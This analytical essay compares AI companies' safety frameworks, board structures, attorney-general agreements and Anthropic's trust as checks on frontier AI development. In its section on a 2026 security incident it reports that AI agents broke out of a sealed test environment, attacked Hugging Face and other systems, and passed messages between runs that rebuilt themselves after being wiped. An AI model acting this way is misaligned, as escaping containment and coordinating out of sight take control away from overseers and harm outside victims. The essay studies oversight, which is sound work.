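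Anthropic no longer halts work automatically when a model crosses a capability threshold. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Crossing the research threshold adds one requirement, that Anthropic commission an outside review if the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their views may arrive after the company has made its decision.

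OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach, and its overlapping *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts cyberattack, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers. A model reaches the second weapons tier, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose risk remains unacceptable after safeguards. The company has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which leads to more false alarms but makes it less likely to miss a real crossing.

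Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level so that a model doesn't reach that level between assessments without warning. An alert leads to closer study and a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

The three companies also differ in who makes these decisions.

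| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who else has a say | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the case depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose | The board can reverse the decision | No one named |
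| Who outside learns of the risk | The public, through redacted reports, and sometimes outside reviewers | The public, through reports on each model, and authorities when the law requires it | Governments, if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety |
| Who changes the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Legal staff oversee changes and present major ones to a board committee | Unnamed corporate bodies review changes |

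The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, helps choose Anthropic's directors. Its approval is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to giving an outsider a right that takes effect when a trigger is met. Google only "aims" to inform governments, and it decides for itself whether the risk is material.

Under the frameworks, the developer measures the indicator, judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and decides whether its safeguards are an adequate remedy. It can also change the terms. In a loan, by contrast, the bank decides what to do about a breach and must agree to any change in the covenant. A crossed threshold therefore mostly creates duties that the company owes to itself, unless a law makes them enforceable.

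### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic's log is the fullest record of how such policies change. Under the first version of its policy, from 2023, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the threshold for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also had to retest after every fourfold increase, so it should have had a warning before a model reached the threshold. After a year, it reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had added much risk.

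The 2024 version replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates and allowed six months between tests instead of three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Under the new version, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt would lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic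 concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Fortune (2025) reported a similar move at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. It now said it might release a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and would consider releasing a "critical" risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

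It is hard for outsiders to judge such changes because a looser AI threshold could reflect either better indicators or a greater tolerance for missing danger. The same was true of the looser loan covenants that Griffin and colleagues studied, but they could separate the two causes because they had decades of bankruptcies to check against.

### The case for flexibility

The companies give two main reasons for wanting room to change their minds. One is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Google adds that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. It considers rival models' capabilities and safeguards when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

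This is a serious argument, but each company that adopts it weakens the others' limits. If one developer releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little risk. Comparing a private fund with its peers has the same flaw when every manager has overpaid. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to explain the comparison publicly if it relies on it when the industry's overall risk is high.

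The other reason is that the science is young. A list of tests written in advance may miss a new danger or raise alarms far too early. Anthropic found its lists of required safeguards for future models "overly rigid". Karnofsky had argued that companies that waited for thorough research before writing any threshold might wait years while their models improved.

Outsiders have mixed feelings about version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI judged that it was better, on balance, for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. The Centre valued the new reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

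The scientific argument is a good reason not to fix the details of a biology test for five years, but it does not justify a framework that leaves unclear who approves a release, because naming that person does not require better science.

### Scores and internal audit

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

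The gap was widest in governance, which includes board oversight. The median score was 20 percent, while the companies' best commitments combined would have earned 75 percent. For having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scored 75 percent, three others scored 25 percent, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit.

Large companies normally have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board so that the managers they examine cannot hide the findings. At an AI developer, they could check whether teams ran the promised tests, whether managers moved a threshold after seeing a result, and whether the board received the same evidence as the chief executive. Because they would still be employees, they could complement outside reviewers but not replace them. Anthropic has an internal review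 and, about once a year, commissions an outside one. The outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, so it could confirm that a risk report was properly approved without checking whether the report was correct.

The scores measure written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they involve judgment. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by one of the paper's co-authors, Siméon Campos. All three large developers have since published new documents. A score of 34 percent therefore shows that a framework lacked much of what these researchers wanted to see, but it is weak evidence of how safe the company's models are.

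### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its most advanced models more slowly. He also promised outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, permanent access to Anthropic equal to an employee's. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which expressed support but was not a pledge.

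Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have since promised stronger internal controls and monitoring under a voluntary White House accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Google also took part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release, and its October report on Argon includes independent testing of weapons, hacking and manipulation risks. Testing a model gives narrower access than Amodei promised, because an embedded evaluator could also look at how the company trained it.

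Embedded access is a permanent information right that doesn't depend on a model crossing a threshold. Its greatest benefit would be to let outsiders check a company's reassuring claims, which they cannot do under any of the frameworks. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a penalty had affected a model's written reasoning, or read the argument that led a team to decide that a model fell just short of a threshold.

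But regulators can know about a problem and still act too late, as bank regulators did with banks already on their watch lists. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to three features of bank supervision that Anthropic's plan leaves out: a bank cannot choose to stop paying its supervisor, the supervisor can move step by step from a question to an order, and there is a power to act at the highest level. They conclude that no AI company has yet described who outside the company can stop anything.

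The first of the proposal's three parts would require a named person, not just a job title or committee, for every important decision. It would also require a written record, made before the company acts, of who challenged the decision and what they said. Anthropic's policy partly meets these requirements because it identifies two decision-makers by office.

The second is a supervisor instead of an evaluator. The companies would pay into an independently managed fund that covers the supervisor's costs. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated amount of compute, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to show that someone has used or tested this power under independent observation, since otherwise it is "a claim,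 not a fact". A test would also expose practical problems, such as a supervisor who does not know whom to call at night. The Treasury's right to appoint bank directors shows why use matters, because banks seem to have worried more about that right once private investors held it.

The third part would have each company publish how long it takes to build a model and how long an independent team takes to check it. If a company finished a new model every four months and reviewers needed six months for each, the fourth model would be ready in month 16, just as the reviewers finished the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They want each company to state in advance which checks it must complete before the next major step.

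The researchers ask only for publication at first, because a company can do that alone without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. This first step is easy to accept, but a company could publish every name and number and still overrule the people who object. A contract, and eventually a law, would make the supervisor's power binding. The researchers admit that companies will try to game the two measures of time, and that fixed rules only shift discretion to whoever defines and checks the trigger. They would give that job to the supervisor, but until one exists, the company would keep its own figures.

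## OpenAI, the attorneys general and the security incident of 2026

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive at any time. It did so once, and he returned to the post five days later.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

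Helen Toner, one of the four, gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. By her account, in October 2023 two executives gave the directors documents about his conduct. The directors told almost nobody of their plans because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

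OpenAI gives a different account. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and searched more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused it. It also found that the directors had acted in good faith but too quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, cited these findings in reply to Toner.

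Outsiders can't settle who was right about Altman's candor, but the directors lacked reliable facts either way. If Toner is right, the chief executive kept things from them, and if the law firm is right, they acted before finding out enough. By contrast, a bank with a loan covenant receives the borrower's accounts every quarter under its contract.

The directors also lacked support. Lenders can press a company after a breach largely because it has few other places to borrow. OpenAI's employees could go elsewhere, so the board risked losing the company by enforcing its decision. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, makes the broader argument in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least that November. The episode is weaker evidence for that claim, since a mission-driven organization would also struggle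 if nearly all its staff threatened to leave.

### The agreements of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, could object because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. Because OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, its nonprofit's beneficiaries include everyone.

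Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware then issued a statement of no objection, conditional on a list of commitments. California and OpenAI signed a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), whose terms are very similar.

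| Term | Permanent or conditional | What activates it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | Permanent, while the foundation keeps its special class of shares | Nothing | Foundation's board |
| Veto changes such as a new mission or a sale of the company | Conditional | The company proposes one of six listed changes | Foundation's board |
| Require safety measures, up to halting a release | Permanent | Nothing | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
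| Attend company board meetings and see the board's papers | Permanent | Nothing | Chair of that committee |
| Use the company's research, models and staff | Permanent, within reason | A need connected with the foundation's mission | Foundation |
| Meet senior company staff quarterly and foundation directors twice a year | Permanent, with extra staff meetings "as needed" | The calendar | Attorney general |
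| Get 21 days' notice, supporting information and paid experts | Conditional | The foundation is about to consent to one of four listed changes | Attorney general |
| Get advance notice of changes to the safety committee's powers | Conditional | A material change | Attorney general |
| Go to court in San Francisco | Conditional | A dispute under the agreement | Either party |

The most important intervention right in the agreement is the safety committee's power to halt a model, which doesn't depend on a tripwire. OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for release, but the committee may halt a model that is within them, so it can still act if the framework misses a danger. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.

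The agreement has two limits. First, it refers to a 2024 board resolution for the committee's detailed powers, and a coalition of critics objected in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this resolution was not public. Second, the strongest step the agreement names is halting a release, but a model can do harm while the company is still testing it. The committee oversees development, so it could presumably demand changes to testing, but nobody outside can be sure how far that authority goes.

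The information rights would only partly have helped the directors of 2023. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, receives whatever the company's board receives. If managers don't tell that board about a problem, Kolter won't learn of it from the board's papers either. The foundation's access to staff and research is potentially more useful, because its board makes the final decision on what access it reasonably needs, but someone still has to know what to ask for.

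The attorney general's right to 21 days' notice is the clearest tripwire right in the agreement. It applies before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own special shares, or a headquarters move out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can then demand more information and hire experts at the foundation's expense. All four triggers concern corporate structure. No specific term requires OpenAI to report a security incident, although it must provide "timely information about its operations" around the regular meetings.

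Enforcement is slower than under a loan contract, where a breach immediately gives the bank new powers. California would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken a term, and the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. AI companies can end or rewrite their safety frameworks alone, but OpenAI can't do this with the agreement, because termination requires both parties' written consent. The attorney general also kept all other legal rights.

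The foundation's control also has gaps. Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation could also choose to give up its special shares. It holds a warrant that gives it extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold in 15 years, and the coalition worries that this gives the foundation a reason to favor speed when its safety committee should be cautious.

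The agreement also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, which contains a tripwire tied to progress in AI. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that test and was safety-conscious enough. The coalition notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be binding.

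### From unexplained traffic to public disclosure

A security incident was the first serious test of these arrangements. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models were running as agents, meaning they carried out tasks with little human direction. Some got out and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

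The main sources on what each party knew, and when, are a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, as summarized by Rosenbacke and colleagues, and California's later lawsuit.

| 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unauthorized traffic appears on OpenAI's network | Some engineers, who do not see its wider significance |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Hugging Face, which informs OpenAI |
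| July | An audit establishes what the traffic meant | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the incident | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a detailed report | The public |
| September | OpenAI discloses further incidents | The public |
| By mid-November | OpenAI acknowledges more than 80 losses of control during testing | California's investigators |

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realized it had lost control only when the victim told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks. It is unclear when Kolter's committee learned of the May traffic.

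The public announcement came seven to twelve weeks after the first sighting of the traffic. For most of that time, the problem was probably that OpenAI had not recognized the traffic's significance. A duty to report "incidents" would have helped little in May, because nobody at OpenAI had yet classified the traffic as one.

A better trigger might have been any unexplained connection from a test environment that is meant to be sealed. If a company had 40 such connections a year, one of them serious, and explaining each to an outside reviewer took a day, the false alarms would take 39 days of work. That is a small burden compared with the harm from one real escape. Halting all testing 40 times a year would be a mistake, so the trigger should start a review, and testing should halt only in cases the reviewer can't explain.

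OpenAI's first attempt at a cure also failed. The agents had been leaving messages for one another across test runs that were supposed to be separate. The company rebuilt the service they were using and wiped the messages, but the agents set up a replacement within days of testing being resumed. An overseer with a right to inspect the cure might have asked whether the agents could do the same thing again.

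The direct damage to outsiders seems to have been limited. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing services were unaffected. The state counted about 700 agents taking part. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

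OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test transcripts, where it eventually found four cases, all of which began in a test environment run by an outside firm. Four cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, so a reviewer who read a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed them all. Anthropic had the records before July but apparently had no reason to search them in this way. The disclosure worked as a tripwire only because Anthropic chose to act on it.

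### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the breach until it showed it could run such tests responsibly. The letter can't compel OpenAI to comply. The states also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers.

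Alabama went further that month and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testimony. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) relied on a section of the state code's chapter on deceptive trade practices and asked for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. These people may know when managers first heard of a problem, which would help investigators. But employees who expect the company to give their names to a state government may be slower to raise concerns.

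California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into security incidents and risks involving the company and its models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

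Delaware's Department of Justice followed with an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, a year after approving the restructuring, as *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2. Delaware may have relied on its role as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, on consumer protection law, or on both. The legal basis affects what it can ask. A charity investigation could cover the foundation's conduct, including what its safety committee knew and did, whereas a consumer case would more naturally cover what OpenAI told the public.

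On November 16 California sued the foundation and the company in San Francisco, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. Its case centers on the gap between the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents and the 27 it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint's other incidents include a June intrusion into non-public data on Australian government websites. No court has ruled on the allegations.

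The state's complaint also dismisses OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri argued that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and stronger safeguards, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and others reported.

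Pusateri's argument about other labs is somewhat persuasive, given what Anthropic found in its own records. But it is a weak defense against the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, which depends on what OpenAI said.

The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled. Either way, the order and the evidence are likely to matter more than the penalty. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the pretrial exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that.

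### Where the power came from

Most of the states' power seems to have come from general law. California could bring its two claims against a company that had never signed anything with the state. Alabama is not a party to the 2025 agreements, yet it issued its subpoena before California did. Anthropic received federal demands without having made any such agreement.

The escape of OpenAI's test agents did not trigger the strongest information right in California's agreement, which comes with a 21-day clock and paid experts. The foundation was not selling the company or changing its mission, and the drafters had not made an escape a trigger.

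The agreement may still have helped in ways outsiders can't easily see. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The quarterly meetings would have been a natural place for that engagement. But whatever the meetings produced did not satisfy the state, which later accused OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries.

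The agreement's main contribution was probably to keep the foundation in control. Under OpenAI's original plan, the nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no say over safety, and the attorneys general could not have used charity law to question the company's safety decisions. Now they can in principle go to court if the foundation's directors, for commercial reasons, fail to halt a dangerous release. California's suit names the foundation as a defendant but does not make that claim.

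Oversight through general law was slow. The subpoena came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the lawsuit seven weeks after that. Investigators had to find a harm or a misleading statement before they could ask a court for anything, and they are still arguing about documents. A contractual duty to report an escape from a test environment within a few days, followed by a right to send in an expert, would have been quicker. But it would have covered only OpenAI, whereas a subpoena can go to any company.

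### The critics' assessment after a year

In October 2026 critics of the restructuring published *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the agreement's first year. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent, mainly because the same people run both organizations. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If removing a company director takes a simple majority of the foundation's board, the other two would need four of those nine to vote to remove a colleague or themselves.

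The second of the two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The foundation appointed him on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. The critics think the timing, so soon after the Hugging Face incident, looks like public relations. They may be right, but he knows far more about the risks than most directors would, and he can still ask hard questions even if he was appointed for appearances. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. That could mean someone already on that board in 2025, but even the critics count his appointment as compliance.

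The report card also faults OpenAI over safety. OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, ending with the Preparedness team shortly before the incident. The critics reasonably doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee such a company, and in 2025 the coalition behind Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to give the safety committee full-time staff. Closing a team doesn't prove that its work stopped, since a company can move people elsewhere, but the escape went unrecognized for weeks.

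Some of the criticism goes beyond the agreement. The report card treats proper staffing of the safety committee as a requirement of the agreement, but the signed California text contains no such term. The critics also say that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word from one statement of the mission, but the agreement preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's announcement describes that mission as including the safe development of the technology. These critics had opposed the restructuring from the start, so their grades are better read as a case for stricter terms than as a neutral audit. Their strongest evidence is the overlap between the boards, which anyone can easily check.

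Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its change from a nonprofit, but his lawsuit did not settle whether the company had kept to its mission either. The case was dismissed in May 2026 without a ruling on that question. The trial did reveal information that the attorneys general's agreement might not have produced. According to the report card, Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. One of them, the chipmaker Cerebras, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. The agreement requires conflict-of-interest policies, but such a contract does not trigger the 21-day notice.

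## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has never been a charity, so attorneys general can't use charity law to question its decisions as they can at OpenAI. Its seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, designed their own outside check by giving an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special share with the right to elect directors. The trust can now choose four of the seven members of Anthropic's board.

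### Seats that grew with time and money

The trust has up to five trustees, who can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic announced the first five in 2023, after a year-long search by its board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. By January 2026 there were three trustees, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* by Fried and Reiter (2026). The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has a background in global health.

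The trust's Class T share carries no right to dividends. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the company's shares and their powers, gave the trust its board seats in stages.

| Stage | What started it, whichever came first | Seats the trust could fill |
|---|---|---|
| First | The creation of the share in 2023 | 1 of 5 |
| Second | May 2026, or $5 billion raised | 2 of 5 |
| Third | May 2027, or $6 billion raised | 3 of 5 |

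Anthropic soon raised far more than $6 billion, including $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, so the trust gained its majority ahead of schedule. The company later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the trust.

The stages work like tripwires, since each has an indicator, a threshold and a right that follows. The indicators, which are the date and the amount raised, are hard to dispute. Anthropic delayed the rights because it believed a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. The amount raised is a rough guide to those effects, because money pays for the computing power behind stronger models.

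But these triggers measured funding and time rather than danger. If Anthropic had built a dangerous model cheaply in 2023, the trust would have had only one seat in five. If its models had stopped improving while investors kept investing, the trust would still have gained its majority. Now that the trust has all its seats, the triggers give it no further power if the models become more dangerous.

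### Finding out and stepping in

Morley and colleagues describe two information rights, one of which is the Class T share's entitlement for the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. Fried and Reiter, who read the 2026 certificate, report that the notice period is five days for certain major transactions. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of comparable changes at OpenAI.

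The other right is broader and needs no trigger. A separate agreement lets the trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit.

Neither right depends on a model's test results or on a security incident. When Anthropic found in 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four tests, the trustees could have asked for the records, but the trust's published terms did not require the company to tell them. The trust's power to approve certain risk reports under Anthropic's safety framework comes closest to a right triggered by danger, but it is weaker than a right attached to the share because the board can rewrite the framework.

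The trustees can't block a release either. Two executives make that decision, and the prospectus gives the trust no power to dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop a model, the trustees would have to learn of the problem, persuade or replace directors, and rely on the board to overrule management. Fried and Reiter think the trust can remove its directors at any time without giving a reason, though the unpublished trust agreement may restrict this.

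Even voting together, the trust's four directors might not have been able to carry some board decisions. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, an unpublished agreement with investors listed decisions that could require either the vote of a director elected by investors or the votes of 61 percent of the directors. Four of seven is 57 percent, so the trust's directors would have needed a fifth vote. In April 2026, the four also included Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. The trustees might have had to replace her before they could overrule him.

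In 2023, Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks. The power to replace directors suits that work, because directors may take the trustees' views seriously even if none of them is replaced. It is much less suited to an emergency, and Anthropic did not design the trust for quick intervention.

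Anthropic could add a danger trigger without giving the trustees control over releases. It could promise to tell them within two days whenever its tests fail to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or whenever a model gets out of a test environment. The embedded evaluators it has promised to admit could also report to the trustees, so that the trustees wouldn't depend on managers to know what to ask for.

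### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, revised it in November and listed on Nasdaq on November 19. It sold shares at $83 each (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026) and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The new structure separates owning the company from controlling it.

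| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9 percent of the total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the total | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors, and little else | No |
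| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F vote stays at 50.1 percent no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the founders decides how to cast it, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the total vote through personal holdings, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they cast about 61 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

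The founders and the trust can thus fill the whole board without public investors' support. The trust has a majority of only one seat, so control of the board depends on the seventh director. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, describes one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the others, so that majority may be less secure than it looks.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust had chosen Narasimhan for the board, and ordinary shareholders had elected Liddell. Because the committee belongs to the board, the trust can influence the committee only through the directors it elects. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, belongs to the foundation and can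 halt a release itself.

The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power has had the side effect of making it easier for a manager to help choose directors.

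The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks the change will come well after the most important advances in AI. He also sees the trust as promoting good corporate governance more than AI safety.

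The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe. The trustees have no specific right to enforce this promise by management. It is also in some tension with the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as making any general slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

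### Who can override the trustees

Critics have long objected that shareholders could undo the trust on terms that Anthropic kept private. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the required percentage or the trust agreement. The Information could describe the threshold only as an "unspecified supermajority", and Fried and Reiter still didn't know the figure in May 2026.

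Outsiders could not tell how large the required majority was, and its size determined whether the founders could protect the trust on their own. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2 percent of the company early that year, or a little under 14 percent together. If the required majority had been 90 percent, the founders could have protected the trust from all the other shareholders, but if it had been 75 percent, they would have needed allies with about another 11 percent.

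Anthropic's public certificate of incorporation shows how the trust got its seats. It also stops the company from diluting them. Anthropic can't change the number of directors without the trust's consent, unless it is adding seats and the trust fills at least half of the new ones. The trust's veto powers are less clear. Fried and Reiter write that it lacks veto rights, yet their table lists a trust veto over changes to the company's public benefit.

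The prospectus shows that the balance has shifted toward insiders. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, probably because the employees' Class E shares carry votes on such special matters. This protects the trustees from outside investors who might put profit ahead of safety, but not from the insiders they are supposed to oversee, who could object to their decisions for the same commercial reasons. The filing also covers the possible loss of the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, whoever held the share.

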